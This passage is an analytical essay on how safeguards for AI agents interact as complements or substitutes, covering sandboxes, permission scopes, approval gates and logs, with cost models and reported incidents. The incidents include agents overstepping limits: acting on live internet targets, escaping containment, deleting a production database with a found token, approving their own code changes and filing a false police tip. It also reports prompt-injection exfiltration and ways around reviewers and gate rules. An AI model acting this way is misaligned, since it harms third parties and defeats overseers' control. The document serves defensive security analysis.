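If nobody responds, r is zero and so is the saving. The saving is also zero if there is a response team but nothing alerts it to the event. With detection and response at 80 percent each, the pair saves $640,000, all of which is interaction effect because neither saves anything alone.

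This has the same form as the model of production in Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the product. The name refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, output depends on the workers' success rates multiplied together, so careful workers are worth most alongside other careful workers, and firms end up grouping them.

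The same reasoning applies to detectors and response teams. Suppose a company has two systems with equal expected losses. One of its detectors notices 90 percent of events and the other notices 50 percent. One of its response teams stops 90 percent of the events it is alerted to and the other stops 50 percent. If the company assigns the better detector and the better team to the same system, it prevents 81 percent of the losses on that system and 25 percent on the other, an average of 53 percent. If it pairs the better detector with the worse team and the worse detector with the better team, it prevents 45 percent on both.

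A long chain can fail often even when every step is fairly reliable. One such chain consists of recording an event, raising an alert, deciding what to do, revoking access and repairing the damage. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 33 percent of the time. Making one step perfect raises this to 41 percent. In a weakest-link system, by contrast, improving one of five equal parts would achieve nothing until the other four improved too.

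The steps also have to happen in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats safeguards as a safety architecture only if, among other things, an alarm brings in someone or something with the authority to act before it is too late. Carlucci and colleagues give the example of a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done the damage. They also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing their internal agents' sessions after the sessions end, so a warning about a piece of code might arrive when the code is already in use. A company with both detection and response can therefore still get little from them if the response comes too late.

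A response is usually worth something even without a detector, since people may notice a problem anyway. If customers report a quarter of all incidents, the response team saves $200,000 without any detector. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) also finds a use for repair alone. In its model, a defender can pay to find weaknesses before an attack, to repair the system faster after one, or both, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely. Depending on the costs, the defender may do best to pay for both, only one or neither.

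Majumdar and Chavan also prove that a defender facing finitely many possible attacks will eventually be protected against all of them if testing always has some chance of finding each remaining weakness, repairs work, and later updates don't undo the repairs. The proof needs these safeguards to work together. Without working repairs, for example, it fails however good the testing is.

With L at $1 million and every control at 80 percent, the four arrangements compare as follows.

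| Arrangement | A alone saves | B alone saves | Both save | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent barriers on one route | $800,000 | $800,000 | $960,000 | −$640,000 |
| A barrier on each of two routes, random faults | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | 0 |
| A barrier on each of two routes, adaptive attacker | 0 | 0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Detection and response | 0 | 0 | $640,000 | $640,000 |

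### When accidents and attacks mix

Most companies face both accidents and attackers. Suppose that half of the $1 million expected loss comes from random faults, split evenly between email and the network, and half from attackers who choose the more open route. A barrier on email alone stops 80 percent of the $250,000 in random losses by email, which saves $200,000, but it doesn't reduce the losses from attackers because they switch to the network. Barriers on both routes stop 80 percent of all losses and save $800,000. One barrier therefore gives a quarter of the full benefit for half the work.

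If s is the share of losses that comes from adaptive attackers, one barrier alone saves $400,000 × (1 − s), both together save $800,000, and the interaction effect is $800,000 × s.

| Share of losses from adaptive attackers | One barrier saves | Both barriers save | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400,000 | $800,000 | 0 |
| 25% | $300,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
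| 75% | $100,000 | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| 100% | 0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |

The barriers are complements if there are any adaptive attackers, but a single barrier is nearly worthless only when attackers cause almost all of the losses. If each barrier costs $300,000, one barrier pays for itself as long as attackers cause less than a quarter of the losses. Above that, neither barrier is worth buying alone, although the pair still brings a net gain of $200,000. A company that tries one control at a time could then end up with none.

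The adaptive share is hard to estimate from past incidents. If attackers slightly prefer email, a company without controls may find that every attack in its records came by email. It might conclude that the network is safe and that an email filter would stop 80 percent of its losses from attacks. Once it installs the filter, the attackers can move to the network, so the filter will prevent far less loss than the company estimated.

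### The same controls against different threats

Two controls can be substitutes against one threat and complements against another. Littlewood and Strigini show how much the threat matters, using the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites and are meant to keep working as long as one server survives. Having 13 servers in different places is a very good defence against fires and floods, because independent accidents will almost never disable all of them. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server faces 13 times the work. If all the servers run software with the same hidden flaw, the extra ones add almost no protection. And if corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole system, each additional server gives an attacker another way in.

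Writers on AI risk often describe several of these relationships at once. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls safeguards complementary layers, not substitutes that designers can choose between. Among its reasons are that checks on an agent's actions cannot fully make up for poisoned information that reached the agent earlier, and that each layer covers gaps left by the others. Layers that cover each other's gaps are backups, which are usually substitutes in the economist's sense. Neither reason shows that a single layer achieves little.

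Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish safeguards that can compensate for one another from critical barriers whose failure opens a route to harm that no other safeguard closes. For example, a badly aligned system may still do little harm if its permissions are narrow, but recovery plans cannot make up for a failure to prevent human extinction. Their analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how often either situation arises.

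If the coding agent deletes the customer database, a backup can largely make up for an approval gate that let the command through, so the two controls are substitutes. But a backup can't make up for the gate if the agent emails the database to a stranger, because restoring the records doesn't remove the stranger's copy.

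## Sandboxing and permission scoping

Sandboxes and permission scopes both limit what an agent can reach, and they are substitutes for some routes to harm because they stop the same events. But a sandbox acts on the machine where the agent's code runs, while services such as the cloud provider enforce permission scopes. Several routes to harm pass through only one of these places.

### How a sandbox isolates an agent

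Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an optional sandbox that relies on the operating system. Anthropic says that a command inside the sandbox, and every program it starts, can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. The command cannot connect directly to the network. Its traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed sites.

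Anthropic says that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's private keys. Without file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access. The two limits are therefore complements against an attacker, and a company that sets up only one may get little protection from it.

Protection also depends on the settings, so two companies that both say they have a sandbox may be protected very differently. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is off until the user turns it on. Even when it is on, commands inside it can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting.

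This sandbox covers only shell commands, so Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends stronger isolation for agents that work unattended. One option is a container, which gives the whole agent its own view of the file system. Containers usually share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, and NVIDIA warns that code in the container can attack it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it provides stronger separation, but it takes more effort to set up. Neither option prevents harm done through access that the company running the agent deliberately allows.

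### What makes up a permission scope

The simplest part of a permission scope is a tool allowlist, which names the tools an agent may use. Claude Code checks such rules against the text of the command before a tool runs. The operating system enforces the sandbox while the command runs, so the sandbox still restricts a permitted command that does more than its name suggests.

There is some evidence of what an allowlist achieves by itself. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed logs from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents do office-style tasks while attackers try to inject instructions. In one defence, a model chose the relevant tools before the agent started work.

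| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 40.2% | not given |
| Classifier that looks for injections | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Allowlist chosen for each task | 6.5% | 69.7% |

With no defence, the agent completed 67.1 percent of tasks, so the allowlist stopped most attacks without visibly reducing the agent's usefulness. This is direct evidence against the view that a single control achieves little. However, the agent used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and every defence faced the same attack. An attacker who knew about the allowlist would adapt the attack to the tools that remained on it, and nobody tested this.

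Credentials are the second part of a scope. Many agents carry long-lived keys. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, criticises these keys because anyone who obtains one can use it, often for everything the service offers. A token that expires soon and works for only one service limits what a thief can do. Expiry protects the company even when nobody notices the theft. Revoking a token helps only if somebody notices, so it is an example of the detection-and-response case.

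The third part is a separate identity for the agent. Users often share their own passwords with agents, and the service then can't tell the agent from the user or grant it fewer permissions. If the agent has its own identity, the company can limit its permissions and revoke its access without locking out the user. Anthropic does this in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The user's credentials stay outside the agent's virtual machine, and each session gets a token with reduced permissions that Anthropic can revoke separately. Common practice is less settled. In February 2026, NIST was still asking how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026).

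### The coding agent in four configurations

Suppose that without controls, the software company's agent runs on the engineer's laptop under her user account, with a cloud credential that gives it full access to the company's cloud account. Her own cloud credential is in a file on the same laptop.

The sandbox is a virtual machine that contains a copy of the repository and nothing else from the laptop. It can connect only to the cloud provider and the mail server. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the cloud credential to the agent's requests, so the agent never holds the credential.

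The scope gives the agent its own identity, permission to reply to customers who write in, and a cloud credential that lasts an hour. The credential lets the agent read error reports and update the test site.

If both controls work as designed, they leave these routes open:

| Route to harm | Neither | Sandbox only | Scope only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent damages other files on the laptop | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
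| Agent deletes or copies the customer database with its own credential | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Agent does the same with the engineer's credential | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Attacker steals the agent's credential and uses it elsewhere | Open | Closed | Open, but the credential can do little | Closed |
| Agent sends a customer false or private information | Open | Open | Open | Open |
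| Agent puts a harmful change into the code | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Sandboxing is the only barrier to the agent damaging the laptop, and permission scoping is the only barrier to it doing damage through its own credential. If the harm comes from honest mistakes, adopting both controls reduces it by the sum of their separate effects.

The agent's credential and the engineer's are two routes to the same database. With only the sandbox, an attacker who controls the agent can use the agent's own powerful credential. With only permission scoping, the attacker can tell the agent to look for the engineer's. Because an adaptive attacker can choose between these equally good routes, either control alone may prevent none of the harm, while both together prevent all of it.

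An agent can also take the second route without an attacker. The AI Incident Database includes a report on PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its coding agent ran into a credential problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a token from a file unrelated to its task. The volume held both the production database and its backups, so one request deleted both, and the company had a 30-hour outage. Narrowing the agent's own credential would not have prevented this, because the agent used a different one.

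The result would be different if the company narrowed every credential the agent might find. At PocketOS, a sandbox could have hidden the file, and a narrower token could have made it harmless. Either would have been enough, so the two controls are substitutes on this route. Whether they are complements can therefore depend on how many credentials the company narrows. If it narrows only the one issued to the agent, the sandbox has to keep the agent away from all the others.

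Sandboxing and permission scoping also overlap on theft of the agent's credential. The sandbox makes theft less likely, and scoping reduces the damage if it happens. Together they reduce harm by as much as two independent barriers on the same route would, even though only the sandbox prevents thefts.

Neither control blocks the last two routes, because the agent's job is to reply to customers and change code. An attacker who can't reach the database can use these routes instead, so the value of the two controls together depends on how much harm the routes allow. For instance, an attacker might extract the customer details in a few error reports, which would probably do much less harm than losing the whole database.

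Sandboxing one tool can achieve less if the agent can reach the same content through another. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), an experiment on attacks through agents' stored memories, tested a sandbox around the tool that recalls memories. With GPT-5.1, attack success fell from 100 percent without the sandbox to 75 percent with it in one condition and 45 percent in another. The attacks that still succeeded did so because the agent could fetch the same content with a second tool. The sizes of these reductions are unreliable because the researchers ran the tests without the sandbox at a different time and with different settings.

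### How complements and substitutes can cancel out

In an invented example of how these routes combine, the expected loss without controls is $1 million a year, split equally among five sources, and a control removes all of the loss from any source it covers.

| Source of loss | Sandbox alone saves | Scope alone saves | Both save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the laptop | $200,000 | 0 | $200,000 |
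| Mistakes with the agent's own credential | 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Attempts on the database with any credential available | 0 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Theft of the agent's credential | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Misuse of permitted emails and code changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |

The controls interact strongly on two of the routes. They are complements for attempts on the database and substitutes for theft of the credential, and these effects cancel out, so the total interaction effect is zero. A company that looked only at the totals would conclude that the controls don't interact.

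Whether the two controls are complements overall depends on the mix of threats. If $100,000 of the expected loss moved from stolen credentials to attempts on the database, each control alone would save $300,000, and both together would still save $800,000. The controls would therefore become complements overall, with an interaction effect of $200,000, though either one alone would still achieve more than a third of what both achieve.

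*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, concludes from the limitations of sandboxes that sandboxing is most effective when combined with defences such as policy enforcement or monitoring. Controls that are substitutes can also prevent more harm together than either does alone, so this conclusion leaves open whether a sandbox prevents much harm on its own.

### Capping the possible damage

Anthropic argues that companies should first limit the damage an agent could do, and only then try to steer its behaviour. It divides risk into the chance of a failure and the harm it could cause. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the possible harm grows as agents get more access. A classifier or a well-trained model will always miss something, while a limit on the agent's environment holds whether the failure comes from a careless user, an attacker or the model itself.

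An internal Anthropic test in February 2026 supports this. A researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by keeping the file out of Claude's reach or blocking the connection. Either measure would have been enough alone, so they too are substitutes against this kind of attack.

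Another case shows why a sandbox can need permission scoping as well. Claude Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's own service, so its network filter allowed that traffic. An outside researcher found that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account at the same service. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was approved. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

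This fix checks whose authority a request uses, so it is closer to permission scoping than to conventional sandboxing. It would have achieved little without the network filter, because the attacker could have sent the documents to another site. The filter alone had left the approved service open to the attacker, so the two checks are complements against an attacker who can choose where to send the documents.

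Limiting the damage an agent can cause also limits the useful work it can do. Anthropic's chat product runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's files, which leaves little to damage but rules out many useful tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely because the potential damage was too great.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models this choice for a company that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. The company's profit is

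(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] · λαθ − d

Here α is how widely the company deploys AI, θ is how capable the AI is, μ is how well prepared the company is to use it, d is security spending, and λ is how costly a breach would be. The first two terms are the benefit of AI minus the cost of fitting it into the business. The third is the chance of a breach, α/(α + d), multiplied by the damage, λαθ. Capability increases the damage because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems proportionally more authority.

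If λθ is greater than 1, the best level of security spending for a given deployment is α(√(λθ) − 1), and the expected loss is α√(λθ). An AI four times as capable therefore doubles the expected loss, even though the company spends more on security. When λ is also greater than 1, better AI can lead a company to deploy less of it. Choi's paradox disappears when companies grant only the access each task needs. With λ and μ both equal to 2, for example, the best deployment falls from 1.5 to 1.0 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, but it would rise to 3.0 if the company kept the AI's authority at its original level.

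In this model, narrower authority and security spending are substitutes for any given deployment, because the loss is a single chance of a breach multiplied by a single amount of damage. Security spending reduces the chance, and narrower authority reduces the damage. The model leaves out the main reason a sandbox and a permission scope might be complements, which is that an attacker blocked on one route could switch to another.

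The model also depends on AI systems getting more authority as they become more capable. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. As Choi acknowledges, this does not show that more capable systems get more authority.

### A sandbox that held and one that failed

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case from July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions without leaving their sandbox. AISI had set several models a cybersecurity challenge and run it 122 times. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

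In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's systems. They didn't need to, because AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, and nobody had told the agents to stay away from outside targets.

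Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agents could do more than their operators intended. The incident gives little reason to prefer either scopes or sandboxes, even though an authority failure seems to call for scopes. Either control could have blocked most of these actions by allowing access only to the necessary download sites. AISI's sandbox had no effective network limits, and AISI's main remedies include finer network controls, which it already used in all its other evaluations.

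OpenAI had a containment failure in the same month. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in cybersecurity evaluations got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

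Many of the agents depended on the same infrastructure, so weaknesses in it affected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI has since added more isolated sandboxes and network controls designed to prevent one compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. If a sandbox fails in this way, narrow permissions can still limit what the agent does next, so sandboxing and permission scoping are substitutes in such cases.

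### Why incidents can't give a control's value

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar disclosures from July and August 2026 by or about OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, AISI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Such accounts are good evidence that a route to harm exists and that particular controls did not close it. But they can't show how much loss a control prevents, because nobody publishes a report when a sandbox blocks a connection or a cloud provider refuses to delete a database.

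Even a very effective control can appear in most recorded incidents. Suppose 1,000 companies run agents in sandboxes and 100 run them without, and a sandbox cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 20 percent to 4 percent. The year's records will contain 40 incidents with a sandbox and 20 without. Someone who read only the incident reports might conclude that sandboxes don't work, although they prevent four fifths of the incidents that the companies using them would otherwise have had.

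Choi cites an IBM finding that 97 percent of organisations reporting AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls for AI. If 97 percent of organisations without incidents also lacked them, the figure would not be evidence that the controls help.

AISI's account is more useful than most because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. But every run had open internet access, so these rates measure only how often agents misbehaved under that condition. To estimate how much network limits help, AISI would have to run the same challenge with the limits in place and compare the results.

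After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same type of evaluation. It found that adding the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The comparison covers several safeguards together, so it does not isolate the effect of a sandbox or a permission scope.

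## Approval gates and logging

Neither a sandbox nor a permission scope stops the software company's agent from sending a customer false information or putting a harmful change into the code. An approval gate can catch these actions before they take effect, and a log can help people limit the damage afterwards. Both need a reviewer, so their value depends on how much that person has to review.

### How an approval gate works

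Every gate has a trigger rule that determines when the agent must stop. OpenAI offers three common settings for its coding agent Codex. Under "on-request", Codex works freely inside its sandbox and asks before going beyond it, for instance to use the network. Under "untrusted", it asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and under "never" it doesn't ask. Calls to outside tools can also trigger a request. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks when a tool labels an action as destructive, so this rule works only if the label is accurate.

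The reviewer then has to judge the action from what the gate displays, which may be only a command. If the agent asks to run a script it has just written, the reviewer has to read the script to know what she is approving.

A user's answer to an approval request can also cover future requests. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule lets the agent run almost any code outside the sandbox without asking again.

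The gate also needs a default for requests that nobody answers. Codex can send requests to a separate model that acts as an automatic reviewer, and if that reviewer fails or takes too long, the action does not run. This is the safe default, but an agent that has to wait for an engineer's approval gets little done overnight. If unanswered requests were approved automatically after an hour, the gate would be nearly useless outside office hours.

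Finally, an approval gate has to identify who gave the approval. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up where coding agents used the same accounts as the staff. For 71 changes to the main code, an agent used a human's account to submit the approval that the gate checked. The gate worked as configured, but it couldn't distinguish the agent from the person. Giving the agent its own identity, which is part of a permission scope, complements the gate because the gate could then refuse the agent's approvals.

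### A reviewer with limited attention

Suppose the engineer has 30 minutes a day for approval requests. A proper check takes one minute and catches 90 percent of harmful actions. If she gets more than 30 requests, she checks 30 and approves the rest unread. She can't tell in advance which ones matter, so with n requests a day the gate catches this share of harmful actions:

0.9 × min(1, 30/n)

She catches 90 percent when there are up to 30 requests a day, but only 9 percent when there are 300.

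Suppose a sandbox removes 84 percent of approval requests, Anthropic's figure for its own coding agent. Suppose also that the expected loss without controls is $1 million a year, half from actions that the sandbox makes harmless and half from actions that still need approval, such as emails to customers. The sandbox alone then reduces the expected loss by $500,000 a year, however many requests there are.

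| Requests a day, without and with the sandbox | Gate alone saves | Gate adds to the sandbox | Both save | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 5 | $900,000 | $450,000 | $950,000 | −$450,000 |
| 100 and 16 | $270,000 | $450,000 | $950,000 | $180,000 |
| 300 and 48 | $90,000 | $281,000 | $781,000 | $191,000 |
| 1,000 and 160 | $27,000 | $84,000 | $584,000 | $57,000 |

With 30 requests a day, the engineer can check every one, and the sandbox and the approval gate are substitutes because she would have caught most of what the sandbox contains. With 300, they are complements. The sandbox halves the loss that the gate could prevent, but it also raises the engineer's catch rate from 9 to 56 percent, so the gate saves three times as much as it would alone. Each of her 30 daily checks saves about $9,400 a year with the sandbox, compared with $3,000 without it. With 1,000 requests,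 she is overloaded even with the sandbox, so the interaction effect is smaller.

More generally, if the sandbox removes a share s of the expected loss and raises the catch rate from q to q′, the two are complements when

(1 − s)q′ > q

If the engineer has too many requests both with and without the sandbox, her catch rate is inversely proportional to their number. The condition is then that the sandbox removes a larger share of the requests than of the loss. Here it removes 84 percent of the requests and 50 percent of the loss.

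The benefit of adopting only some of the controls therefore depends heavily on which one the company picks. With 300 requests a day, the gate alone saves 12 percent as much as both controls together, while the sandbox alone saves 64 percent as much.

The company could also reduce the engineer's workload by narrowing the rule that triggers the gate. If the gate required approval only for the 48 requests that would still need it with a sandbox, it would save $281,000 even without the sandbox, and the interaction effect would be zero. Some of the apparent complementarity therefore comes from assuming a gate that requires approval too often. But a narrow rule is hard to enforce without a sandbox. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, notes that a reworded command can get past a rule that matches text, and that an agent allowed to run its own code can make network requests that bypass the gate.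 A sandbox can block those requests unless the agent asks for approval.

The model also assumes that harmful requests look like harmless ones. If the engineer could recognise harmful requests at a glance, extra requests would take more of her time but wouldn't lower her catch rate much.

### How carefully people review requests

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Its usage data showed the 93 percent approval rate, and the sandbox it then added cut the number of prompts by 84 percent, which supports the assumption that a sandbox removes most requests. A user who spent the same total time on prompts could then spend about six times as long on each one. But Anthropic doesn't report whether users did this, or whether they caught more harmful actions.

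*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common safeguard, used by 63 percent, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64 percent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. By kind of action, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

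People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The survey was too small to show whether this difference was real. Careful code reviewers may check actions less closely because they can go back over finished code, whereas an approval request interrupts their other work and requires them to predict what an action will do. However, respondents who inspected line-by-line code changes looked more closely at four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands.

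Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave their agents more freedom compensated with other precautions, and found none. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among respondents who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more freely.

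These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, and approving a familiar action without a close look can be sensible. The survey also didn't count requests, so it can't test the attention model. Wu and colleagues leave the hypothesis that scrutiny falls as requests rise to future work. The nearest evidence is a weak correlation of 0.22. Respondents who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to admit accepting code they didn't fully understand.

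Some users may be supervising by watching the agent instead of approving each action. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more, according to Anthropic. In the survey, 57 percent watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. Respondents intervened more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34 percent). Watching may therefore be a poor substitute for an approval gate against the most harmful actions, although risky commands may just be rarer than misunderstandings.

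### When limits replace approvals

In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) argue for asking people for approval less often. They describe Azure SRE Agent, a product that gives a language model tools, a place to run code and access to live cloud resources. They use narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and approval gates, but after a year in production they consider such restrictions not enough on their own. If every meaningful action needs approval, they argue, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time".

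They therefore put controls in the software around the agent, where the agent can't inspect or change them, so that it can safely do more without asking for approval. They still favor human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. For actions that the outside controls make safe, those controls replace approval, so the two are substitutes.

OpenAI's documentation, by contrast, describes the sandbox and the approval policy as "two layers that work together". Under the on-request setting, Codex asks for approval when it needs to cross the sandbox's boundary, so without a sandbox, little would trigger a request except certain calls to outside tools.

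The two companies disagree less than this suggests, because both designs let actions inside the limits run without approval, so a person or a reviewing model can concentrate on the rest. A gate can also make a strict sandbox practical, as OpenAI's design shows. Codex blocks network access by default, so without a way to request exceptions, any task that needed the network would fail, and a company might respond by leaving the network open all the time. With a gate, the engineer can allow one connection and keep the others closed.

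An automatic reviewer changes the calculation, because it doesn't get tired. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automatic reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

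With manual approval, users would have received all 720 requests. If the automatic reviewer catches the same share of harmful actions however many requests it sees, the sandbox no longer improves the gate by reducing the number of requests. In the attention model, a gate that always caught 90 percent would be a substitute for the sandbox at any volume, as in the first row of that model's table.

OpenAI's reviewer comes close to that catch rate in tests on artificial cases. It refused 90.3 percent of overeager actions. For actions caused by prompt injection, it refused 99.3 percent in three categories of attack, and 90.2 percent when the researchers included other categories such as deleting data. However, testers found ways to mislead it. A model that deliberately hides its aims could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.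 The tests also don't show how the reviewer would perform without a sandbox, when it would have to judge almost 14 times as many actions.

### When a log helps to stop harm

Only 20 percent of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. Default settings may be one reason. Codex comes with a sandbox and an approval policy, but its log export is off by default. Even when someone enables it, the text of users' prompts is hidden by default.

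A log is more useful for stopping harm in progress when somebody reads it often. Suppose an attacker steals a credential and uses it to cause $10,000 of damage a day for 30 days. If the company checks its log daily and revokes the credential, it loses at most $10,000. Weekly checks limit the loss to $70,000, and a check after 30 days prevents none of the loss. If the attacker does all the damage in one minute, even daily checks are too late.

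Live review works better with a well-designed permission scope, because the company also needs a credential that it can revoke without shutting down everything else. A strong sandbox may make live review less effective. For example, Claude Cowork's virtual machine hides the agent's activity from the security software on the user's computer. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this "is not the same as live monitoring".

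Logs can be more useful when a separate control alerts people to check them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes security software that raises an alert about unusual activity on a computer. Another AI agent then reads the Codex log to explain the activity, and the log helps the security team decide how to respond.

Reviewing the log afterward can replace approval if the company can easily undo the action. The engineer could let the agent change the test site freely and reverse any bad changes the next morning. She can't take back an email to a customer, so the log is a poor substitute for an approval gate on emails.

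### The false police tip

A case from July 2026 shows how long a recorded action can go unnoticed. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Claude sent in a tip as if it were a witness, saying it might have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

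Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the incident. The company had told Claude not to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". An approval gate on form submissions could have stopped the tip.

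Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in their own records. Both organisations had a record of the tip for more than two months without knowing about it. The delay probably did little harm in this case because the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, though the police called it "unacceptable".

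Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four categories of cases and says those found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Logs are valuable here because they can reveal ways around a control that its designers didn't think of.

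Anthropic responded by changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the internet shutoff. Anthropic plans to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is thus using a network limit as a substitute for monitoring that it doesn't yet trust, and in the meantime it can't run internal tests that need the live internet.

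### Investigation and deterrence

Even a log that nobody read in time can help a company find out what happened and prevent a repeat, but this depends on finding the right records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. The company came across these in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

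Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would have needed about 150,000 hours. Limited human attention is therefore a problem for logs as well as approval gates, and a company that records everything may need automatic review to learn much from it.

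The records also have to contain the right details, such as whether an approval came from a person or an agent. At the financial technology start-up, the code platform recorded an agent's approvals the same way as a person's. *Who Approved This?* concludes that nobody can now reconstruct who made the decisions. Giving agents separate identities would have made both the gate and the log more useful.

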